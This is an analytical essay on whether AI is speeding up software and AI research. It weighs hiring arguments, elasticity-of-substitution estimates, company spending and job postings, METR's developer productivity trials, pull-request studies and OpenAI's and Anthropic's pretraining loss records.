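The LessWrong readers who argued over Newman's forecasts in January 2025 also disagreed about what AI companies' hiring implied. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had suggested that fast, cheap engineering might bring a tenfold gain in research labour. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong and expected a doubling at most, replied that AI companies have vast amounts of money and would already have hired more competent engineers if a shortage were holding them back. He added that coding tools already sped up formulaic programming, and that academics and open-source programmers were trying many small experiments whose results the companies could read for free. He therefore expected that the companies had about as much mid-level engineering labour as they could use, and that AI which supplied more of it would change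 little.

He thought the companies' real shortages were of computing power and senior researchers' judgment. He assumed that their chips were already in use around the clock, and mentioned that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, had trouble getting access to chips. AI systems working as engineers would worsen the shortage of computing power, because they would run on chips that could otherwise run experiments.

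Greenblatt answered that AI companies would be very happy to employ engineers about as good as their median hire who cost almost nothing, worked ten times as fast and never stopped. A company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it likes, start and stop them at will, and avoid most of the trouble of managing staff. The AI engineers could also rewrite experiments to use less computing power, which would ease the shortage that worried Ruthenis.

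Greenblatt also estimated the cost of one person managing 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, if each copy spends three-quarters of its time waiting for experiments. A working copy writes 70 tokens a second, and customers paid $15 per million tokens written. Fifty copies would write about 28 billion tokens a year and cost about $400,000, which is $8,000 a copy, or less than $4 for each hour a copy works. He left out the text the copies read, which costs less per token. He called the total comparable to salaries, and probably much less than AI companies would be willing to pay for top employees.

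Another reader pointed out that if a company spent as much on chips for experiments as on running the copies, each copy would have only about one high-end chip. Greenblatt expected companies to spend at least five times as much on experiments as on running the AI engineers. A researcher with 2,000 chips at $2 an hour each would use $35 million of computing a year. At that rate, the 50 copies would pay for themselves if they made one researcher's chips just over 1% more productive.

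The same figure also supports Ruthenis's argument. A human engineer paid $1 million a year would cover their salary by making those chips 3% more productive. If companies turned such engineers away, they apparently expected a smaller gain.

Newman, who posts on the forum as snewman, said his view was closer to Ruthenis's, but for a different reason. In his experience, managing junior programmers sometimes took more work than doing the job himself, because they did not understand the situation well enough to make good choices. He had never been the only technical lead of a team more than about five times as productive as he was alone, and could not imagine handing out enough work for ten. He said AI research might be different, since the code for an experiment does not have to last for years. If he is right, labour at $4 an hour costs more than it appears to, because a senior person must also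 spend time assigning and checking the work.

### What a refusal to hire can show

In a competitive market, companies buy an input until one more unit is worth only what it costs. *Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs) applies this textbook result to a future market for machine intelligence, where the price would reflect what the last unit adds to output. The same logic limits what hiring decisions can reveal. If a company declines to hire one more engineer at $1 million a year, that shows the next engineer is worth less than $1 million a year to it, but not how much it would gain from thousands more at $1,000 each.

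Suppose a company employs 1,000 engineers at $1 million each, and the price of an equally good engineer falls to $1,000. If the company has no use for a 1,001st engineer, it gains only the payroll saving of $999 million a year. If the value of the next engineer falls to a quarter each time the staff doubles, the company will employ about 32,000 engineers and gain $1.9 billion a year. If that value only halves with each doubling, the company will employ a million and gain $6.9 billion. In all three cases, it would have employed the same 1,000 engineers at the old price.

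The premise that AI companies had stopped wanting engineers is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Existing employees have to interview, train and supervise each new hire, so a company growing that fast may want many more people than it can absorb. The totals include sales and office staff, so they don't prove a shortage of engineers, but they give no sign that the companies had all the staff they wanted.

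Hiring also can't show the value of something nobody sells. In 2025, companies could not have hired, at any salary, an engineer ten times as fast as the best people in the field or a researcher with better judgment than anyone alive. Both would be new capabilities, so the companies' past choices set no upper limit on their value.

The hiring argument is therefore fairly strong against forecasts that AI will supply somewhat more ordinary engineering at somewhat lower cost. It is much weaker against forecasts of a hundredfold fall in price, and it does not count against forecasts of AI that is faster or better than anyone a company could hire. Greenblatt's proposal combined a very low price with high speed. Ruthenis's stronger point, about chips and judgment, does not depend on whom the companies hired.

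### Estimates from four AI companies

A single refusal shows one point on a company's demand curve, but a company's responses to price changes over several years can show more. Whitfill and Wu applied this idea in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They report 27 firm-years (one company in one year), although the periods they list for the four companies add up to 25.

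They assume that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and research computing for the amount of research it wants to do. The mix then depends on relative prices:

ln(*K*/*H*) = σ · ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

Here *K* is computing power for research, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is average pay, *r* is the price of computing power and σ is the elasticity of substitution between staff and computing power. If companies use twice as much computing power per employee when its price halves relative to pay, σ is 1. If they use six times as much, σ is about 2.6, and if they use the same amount, σ is 0. Whitfill and Wu let the constant differ between companies, so that a company that always uses a lot of computing power per employee does not distort the result.

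This method gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes staff and computing strong substitutes. Extra AI labour could then largely make up for a shortage of chips.

In an alternative version, researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, and these become more expensive as models grow. The useful input is then the number of such experiments, which is research computing divided by the computing used for training, *T*. The equation becomes:

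ln(*K*/*H*) = σ · ln(*w*/*r*) + (1 − σ) · ln(*T*) + constant

This version gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. With perfect complements, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the company also runs more large experiments.

The two results clash because computing became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. If chips become ten times cheaper and training runs a hundred times larger, an hour on a chip costs a tenth as much, but a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Over these years, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If research depends on the number of chip hours, companies bought far more of an input as it became cheaper, which suggests that it can replace other inputs. If research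 depends on the number of full-size experiments, they spent a larger share on an input as it became more expensive, which suggests that other inputs cannot easily replace it.

The data don't show which of the two versions is right. No public figures track how much computing each company used for research over time, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training computing for every company and year, a ratio they took from a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, although the model treats that number as something companies choose. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

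The assumption also puts training computing on both sides of the second equation, and subtracting it from both sides leaves only headcount on the left. The −0.10 therefore means that headcount hardly changed with relative prices once training computing is taken as given. The equation accounts for 98% of the variation in the data partly because training computing is on both sides.

Other evidence does not support the ratio itself. Wu and a different coauthor reported in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) that even large training runs use only a small part of the research budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The definitions may differ, and an error that stays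 the same every year would affect only the constant. But the ratio is unlikely to have stayed the same from 2014, when DeepMind trained small game-playing systems, to 2024.

The other inputs are rough too. The headcounts include sales and office staff. DeepMind's accounts give reliable pay data up to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016–18, but most other pay figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. In years when a company released no major model, Whitfill and Wu assumed it used as much training computing as the year before. They also had to guess which chips each company was renting. The table shows how their estimates change with the data and method.

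| Data or method | Elasticity using total computing | Elasticity using large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call the results similar in all their tests, but this is true only of the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, the different price calculation gives 0.89, slightly on the side of complements. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it does not rule out complements either.

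They see merit in both versions. The data for total computing are better, but if that version were right, adding training computing to the equation should not have changed the result. This objection is weaker than usual because they calculated research computing from training computing. They are both among the nine economists on the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which describes the pair's findings as inconclusive.

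The difference between the two estimates would matter a great deal to a forecast. Suppose staff make up a third of research costs, which is about the share that one estimate of model training costs attributes to researchers' pay. With the production function from the economic models above, ten times as much labour raises research effort 3.2-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, 2.2-fold if it is 1, and not at all if it is zero. These figures describe adding more researchers of the usual kind. Whitfill and Wu treat all staff as equally skilled and fast, so their estimates cannot show the effect of better or faster researchers.

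### Chips and staff in company accounts

More recent spending figures are better than those for 2014–24, but they cover few companies. Epoch AI broke down the 2025 costs of Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese companies published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of its own projections. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

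| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total costs | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Computing for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | at most 2,900 | 48 | 72 |
| Research computing per dollar spent on staff | at least $1.41 | $2.96 | $2.54 |

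Anthropic's staff figure is an upper limit because it includes every cost other than computing. All three companies spent more on computing than on everything else combined, as Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* also points out.

These figures support Ruthenis less than they seem to, because a company can spend a large share of its budget on an input that is not in short supply. A company that wants the most research for its money moves spending between chips and people until an extra dollar would add as much research on either. As in Hulten's theorem, the shares show only how much a small change in each input would matter. To predict the effect of a tenfold change, a forecaster also needs the elasticity, for which the conflicting values are 2.58 and zero.

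According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its computing bill has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, and both companies have also had to serve many more customers.

AI companies' use of their own coding agents tests the hiring argument more directly. If these companies had all the engineering labour they could use, they would have little reason to spend scarce chips on AI engineers. But Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices customers pay. This agrees with the 100-fold rise in six months that OpenAI reported in July, which is a doubling every four weeks.

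OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments, so it apparently expected the agents' work to be worth at least as much. This is good evidence that AI companies have a use for more engineering labour, but weaker evidence of how much that labour is worth, because individual researchers don't pay for the agents they use and OpenAI has a commercial interest in its staff trying its products. A rapid rise can also start from a very low level.

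The agents of 2026 are also far more capable than the model in Greenblatt's calculation, so researchers may use them more because they can do things earlier agents could not, rather than because engineering labour has become cheaper. Heavy use also does not imply a tenfold speed-up, since a company would pay a great deal even for the doubling that Ruthenis allowed for.

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Yet the best openly available model on Epoch's combined measure of hacking ability, made by Z.ai, scored as well at its release as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. If progress depended only on computing, and the leaders' computing grew fourfold a year, a company with a tenth as much would be about 20 months behind.

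Something other than chips therefore seems to have made up for more than half of that gap. Skilled staff could have done so, as one would expect if labour can replace computing. But Chinese companies can also train their models on the output of the leaders' models, and repeating a result is easier than finding it first. Neither of these last two advantages would help a company at the frontier. The calculation also compares total spending, not the computing that went into each model, and covers only one kind of ability.

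### Whom AI companies want to hire

Most AI companies keep their budgets secret, but their job postings are public. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) compares the number of open positions at leading AI companies in early March 2026 with the number a year earlier. Sales and related roles had become the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

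| Share of open positions | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI, a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

The small share of research openings is consistent with Ruthenis's view. It is also consistent with a coming explosion, since AI may already have been doing some of the work that new researchers would have done. A simpler explanation is that a company whose revenue is growing quickly needs salespeople. The figures are shares of all open positions, so the number of research positions could have risen while their share fell.

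Denain and Hutcheson add that one posting may lead to ten hires or none, and that postings cover the jobs a company is trying to fill, not the staff it has. The most valuable researchers may never answer an advertisement, because companies approach them directly.

Other postings better indicate what the companies lack. OpenAI had 21 open positions in its effort to design its own chips, about 3% of the total. Anthropic, which was not designing chips, was recruiting engineers and lawyers to oversee building and leasing data centres. It also wanted people to build the simulated tasks on which models practise, while xAI had 27 openings for people to produce or label training data. The companies evidently thought computing power and training material were worth considerable effort to obtain. That is consistent with Ruthenis's view of the shortages, though the companies needed people to overcome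 them.

The growth in jobs helping customers use AI is relevant to the wider economy. Anthropic and OpenAI were recruiting engineers to work with a customer's staff, find uses for AI and connect it to existing systems. Denain and Hutcheson infer that customers were struggling to make full use of the products. If so, the models could already do more than most customers used them for. Similarly, factory owners at first used electric motors only to turn their old shafts.

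### What customers buy

According to the venture investor Tunguz, the 1% of companies that spend most on AI spend $89,000 a year on it per engineer, about 40% of the cost of a senior engineer. The median company spends $137. Tunguz invests in technology, and the published figures do not show how he chose the companies, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

A company that pays $89,000 presumably expects at least that much in return. The median company can buy the same models at about the same prices, so price does not explain why it buys so little. It may have less software to write, or it may not yet have learned to use AI well. Revealed preference works badly in the second case, because a company's spending shows a tool's value only if the company knows what the tool can do. The low median is therefore weak evidence that AI has little to offer ordinary firms, and many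 of the high spenders may still be experimenting.

When prices fall, the change in total spending shows how strongly demand responds. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that computing costs were falling quickly as chips and software improved, but total spending kept rising because use was growing even faster. This is known as the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal. If the price of AI work falls to a tenth and customers buy thirty times as much, their spending triples.

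When spending rises after a fall in price, most of the work customers now buy is work they did not buy at the old price. Under the reservation price test, AI has made that work newly affordable. But AI models were also improving and more people were learning to use them, and either change would have raised spending even at constant prices. The figures do not separate these effects, so the rise in spending does not prove that the extra work is valuable or that lower prices alone caused it.

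Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a company uses AI to cut costs or to sell something new. Chatterji and colleagues, one of whom was OpenAI's chief economist when the paper came out, explain that the same tool can raise or lower employment. If AI makes each worker more productive and customers buy much more when the price falls, the company will hire. If customers buy only a little more, one worker can replace several colleagues.

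Software companies' hiring does not clearly fit either pattern. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that American job postings for software developers had partly recovered by June 2026 but were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings overall were about the same as before the pandemic. The share of postings that are for software developers also rose in most other large, developed economies, but not in Germany or France. The recovery suggests that some employers are using AI to build more software, since a company that only wanted to replace programmers would not advertise for more of them. But postings can recover for reasons unrelated to AI, and the shortfall is consistent with some replacement.

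AI companies are trying to sell new kinds of products. In March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson found that OpenAI had 15 open positions for a consumer device, apparently portable and with a camera, and seven in robotics. Google DeepMind had nine in robotics. These products are new to the companies, but the postings do not show whether AI enabled the engineers designing them to do anything new.

Chatterji and colleagues expect companies to need new processes to get the most from AI, as factory owners did with electricity. Their paper is a research agenda and has no data on how many companies are building such processes. When AI is added to an existing process, it should help most near the end, where fewer later steps can delay the work. In a software company, for example, faster coding may only lengthen the queue for review, while a better sales assistant can raise sales directly.

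### Investors, rivals and bets on the future

All of these inferences assume that a company spends money on AI because it expects the work to be worth the price. But it may instead do so because it hopes investors will reward it for appearing to lead in AI, or because its competitors have bought AI tools.

Companies may spend on AI for fear of falling behind, which can make their spending a poor guide to what AI adds to the economy. Suppose two companies each earn $5 billion a year from the same market. AI does not enlarge the market, but a company that used it alone would take all the customers. Each company would therefore pay up to $5 billion a year to avoid being the only one without it. Once both have paid, the market is divided as before and customers may be no better off. Both choices were sensible and correctly reflect what AI was worth to each company, but the gain to the economy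 could be close to zero.

Investor pressure is a less convincing explanation for the AI companies' own spending. Axios relayed a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened in the spring of 2026 because the company spent so heavily on computing, while Anthropic had gained from its restraint. Anthropic's spending has since grown faster than OpenAI's. Pressure from investors who favor restraint would not explain a computing bill that quadruples every year.

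But investors pay for much of the research. Anthropic's costs in 2025 were more than twice its revenue, and Z.ai's costs in the first half of that year were more than eleven times its revenue. Anthropic's revenue of $4.5 billion did cover the $2.7 billion it spent on computing to serve customers. The money for research is a bet on what future models will earn, so it reflects what companies and investors expect AI to become and is not independent evidence that those expectations are right.

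Shortages distort the evidence in the opposite direction. When suppliers have to turn away customers, some of whom would have paid more than the going price, total sales understate what AI was worth to buyers. Axios estimated that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, including in power contracts and data centres they would not use until later, but found that the industry was still not buying enough computing to meet demand.

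Price changes unrelated to what AI can do would give cleaner evidence. A company could charge randomly chosen research teams more for computing and see what each team gave up. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised experiments to measure how well labour and computing replace each other. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI researchers. There are no public figures for spending on running AI researchers, which would show most directly how much AI labour the companies choose to buy.

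## Experiments and output counts

Companies' spending on AI reflects their expectations, which can be wrong. Researchers can also measure AI's effect on work more directly, by timing people on similar tasks with and without it, or by counting what people produce before and after they adopt it. Most of these studies concern software, because programmers leave a dated record of nearly every change they make.

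### METR's trials with experienced programmers

METR ran the best-known trial in the first half of 2025, with AI tools that programmers have since replaced. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 developers who did 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI use on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

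The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer with AI, and afterwards the developers still believed it had saved them 20%. The slowdown is imprecise because the study included so few people, and could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Even so, the gap between belief and result is a reason to be careful with self-reported speed-ups from any year.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, though both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

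METR warned that it had probably underestimated these savings, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks that they did not want to risk having to do without AI, and one avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. A participant in the first trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he, too, had held back daunting tasks and large, open-ended new projects.

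Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take ten hours by hand and nine hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If the developer submits only the first nine to a trial, the trial measures a saving of 10%. Over all ten tasks the saving is 27 hours, or about 25%. But that counts the tenth task as 18 hours saved, which is right only if the developer would have spent 20 hours on it without AI. If the task was worth at most five hours of work, the developer would have skipped it without AI, and doing it in two hours is a gain of three hours. The total gain is then 12 hours.

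*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) uses METR's data to explore how much selection might matter. Its estimates of the speed-up range from 5% to 25%, depending on the task and the developer. A combined estimate that deliberately leans high is still a modest 20%, compared with about 6% for the whole trial. The analysis covers only tasks that developers were willing to submit, so it has little bearing on those they kept back.

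### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records that METR lacked, from before most of the programmers used AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized company that makes customer support software for other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

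The company came close to its goal in April 2026, the tenth month. Output barely changed when the officer announced the target. It rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and kept rising as the developer used it more.

Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before they had AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use of AI had not changed. On the strictest version of this comparison, AI raised output 1.5-fold. The rest of the doubling may have come from other changes at the company, or from effects of AI that all developers shared, which the comparison subtracts. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect remains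 uncertain.

Developers could have split their work into smaller pull requests to meet the target, but the added pull requests were larger, and a higher share of them were new features and bug fixes. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that the company later reverted stayed flat, which is reassuring, though reverts only reflect faults that somebody noticed. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

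Most of the gain was in repositories created since 2022, and older ones barely gained at all. This helps reconcile the study with METR's first trial, whose participants all worked on mature projects, and it supports Newman's warning about generalising from small, new projects. Senior and junior developers gained about equally.

The extra code had to go through review, where a colleague checks each change before it joins the main program. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to check. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Whether that was a loss depends on how good the automated reviewers were, which the count of merged changes does not measure. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written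 changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

A doubling is large compared with the gains in earlier studies. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to spot AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million code changes by 160,097 developers. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, they estimated a 3.6% gain in output by the end of 2024. Only experienced programmers gained, although beginners used AI for more of their code. In another study, which He and colleagues cite, 16,223 Microsoft engineers produced about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. The studies used different methods, so the rising figures are only weak evidence of a trend.

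### From lines of code to products

Much work remains between a merged pull request and a product that somebody uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) follow more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where most open-source programmers store their work. They compare developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers who had not, around the date of adoption. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved changes to a program) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

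The gains were smaller at each later stage. The table's figures for lines of code and pull requests come from the trade publication LeadDev.

| Stage | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 741% |
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |
| Total use of apps in four marketplaces | none |

LeadDev gives 20% for releases, perhaps because that figure covers only the newest kind of tool. The four app marketplaces had moderately more new apps, but customers' total app use did not increase.

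One would expect this narrowing if the later stages still depend on people, as in Amdahl's law. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, even lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume between tasks. With that elasticity and equal weights on AI and people, the production function from the economic models gives 24% more output when AI's contribution is multiplied by 2.8, and only 26% more when it is unlimited. If the estimate is right, AI that writes code still faster would add almost nothing to the number of releases, but AI that can review, test and decide what to build would add a lot.

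The estimate reflects how people worked when the data were collected, and they can reorganise. At the company that He and colleagues studied, review became the bottleneck, and the company automated much of it within months. A forecaster who had treated human review as a fixed limit would have been wrong there, at least about how many changes the company could merge.

Other causes may also contribute to the narrowing. An agent may save its work more often than a person does, which adds commits without adding work. Some projects started with the newest agents may not have been released yet. According to Anthropic, its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this figure implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive, well short of eight times.

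People have only so much time to use apps, and faster programming cannot remove this final constraint. Developers built the additional apps only after costs had fallen, so by the reservation price test many were probably worth little more than they now cost to make. The usage figures miss some value, since a program that someone writes to keep their own accounts would not appear in a marketplace. They are still evidence that cheaper code has not given the public much that it badly wanted and could not get before.

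### Choosing experiments

Newman and Ruthenis both expected that, even after AI could write the code, judgment about what to try would limit AI research. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, tests part of that judgment with eight problems in AI research. The model designs experiments and draws conclusions from the results, but a fixed coding agent runs them, so the model's own programming skill doesn't affect the score. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers to attempt the problems with the same computing budgets.

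The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each problem. It got roughly as much out of the benchmark's budget of 40 hours on one chip as the best expert would get out of 92 hours. Across 20 models released since 2023, this efficiency doubled every 14 months (a 1.8-fold gain per year) until December 2025 and has doubled every three months (a 16-fold gain per year) since then, though the recent rate rests on less than a year of data.

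This result is serious evidence against the view that AI speeds up only the typing. The gain is still a multiplier, because an expert with enough extra chips could presumably reach the same score. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the models' progress to shallow and moderate optimisation, with few novel ideas, which fits Cunningham and Shetty's picture of agents that quickly find the easy improvements. The problems also run on a single chip, have answers that are easy to check, and are given to the models in advance. *TasteVal* does not measure the separate skill of deciding which problem deserves a year of a laboratory's time.

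Other limits probably make the experiment understate the advantage. The best agent cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts, and Jaffe and Sherburn made only a limited effort to get the most out of the models. A company with more money to spend on each problem would probably see a larger advantage.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

If AI were already speeding up AI research, the quality of new models should improve faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, contains a previously private OpenAI record of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to use such records to agree on safety limits.

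Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's log-perplexity, or loss, where lower is better. The tester gives the model the words "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to the word that came next, such as "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in a test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. If the model gave the right token a probability of 20%, that token's loss is 1.61.

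In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026), with Cunningham, fitted a trend to the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. Each model was tested on the same code from OpenAI's own programs, which none of them had trained on. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then about seven times faster, by about 0.156 a year. Equivalently, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token grew by about 2% a year before that date and about 17% a year afterwards. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of training runs, would have suggested a slowdown.

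AI's help with research is one possible cause. Pachocki treats this mostly as a prospect, writing that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have caught up through ordinary human research and the chips it had accumulated in the meantime. The user considers this the default explanation but does not claim to know it is true.

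The record fits a catch-up quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss was almost the same for GPT-5.2 as for GPT-4, nearly three years earlier, and that the improvement began with GPT-5.3. This flat stretch makes the later fall look steeper. Averaged over the whole period since late 2022, loss fell only about twice as fast as under the old trend.

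Anthropic's record, which Kaplan (2026) published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points the same way. According to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in earlier years. Anthropic's staff also use AI heavily, so one would expect a sharper break there if AI's help were the main cause. Still, both companies seem to have sped up in the same year, and a catch-up at OpenAI cannot explain Anthropic's speed-up. The two companies use different test texts, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

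Measurement might also contribute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the shape was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, since OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the new tokens are longer, the change could have hidden some progress in 2024 and flattened the early trend. Techkoll reports that METR's own figure ranges from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

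The training data also matter because the test consists of code. Raschka suggests that some gains may come from working out how much code to include in training, and a model trained on more code should predict code better even if it improves at little else. In small-scale experiments with public methods from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) found that better data had made pretraining 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

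A faster fall in loss also does not necessarily mean that models' capabilities are improving faster. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index has a matching break in 2026. In a note of 5 December that Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning before an answer. Improving this raises benchmark scores but barely changes loss, and OpenAI's models may have relied on it more at some times than at others. Kaplan similarly notes that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and get rewards.

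Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress loss doesn't measure. Among open models that reason before they answer, the Epoch score at a fixed level of loss rises about 52% as fast as the score of the best open models. If the same held at the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is uncertain, progress could continue at half its usual pace while loss stayed flat. This probably happened at OpenAI from 2023 to 2025, when its loss was flat.

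In a report on Anthropic, METR estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the past year's acceleration in the company's AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips, so the chips should be counted separately. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. If AI doubles the effective labour alone, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its chips, progress doubles. On his estimate, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls to less than half. The two figures measure different things, because Tadepalli's does not credit AI with the added chips, some of which the company might not have wanted without better AI.

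The loss curve is not enough to determine whether the gain is a multiplier or a new capability. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5, so for a while OpenAI was recovering a level it had already reached. GPT-6.2 went well beyond that level. But nobody knows in advance which abilities come with which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, remarked in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the scale.

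### Trials that could detect a new capability

Researchers often give everyone the same task and compare how long it takes with and without AI. For example, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a trial of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, in which every programmer had to write the same simple web server as fast as possible. Reported speed-ups from randomised trials of this kind range from 21% to 56%.

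A trial like this can measure only a multiplier. The researchers must time people working without AI, so they have to pick a task that those people can finish in an afternoon or so. Even if AI did the task in a second, the trial would show only a faster way to get a web server. In Cunningham and Whitfill's formula for the value of a cheaper task, the trial measures the cost before and after, but not how many more times people would do the task at the new cost. METR's trials came closer to ordinary work by letting developers choose their own tasks. But METR then decided at random whether they could use AI, so the developers avoided tasks they would not have done without it, which are the ones where a new capability would appear.

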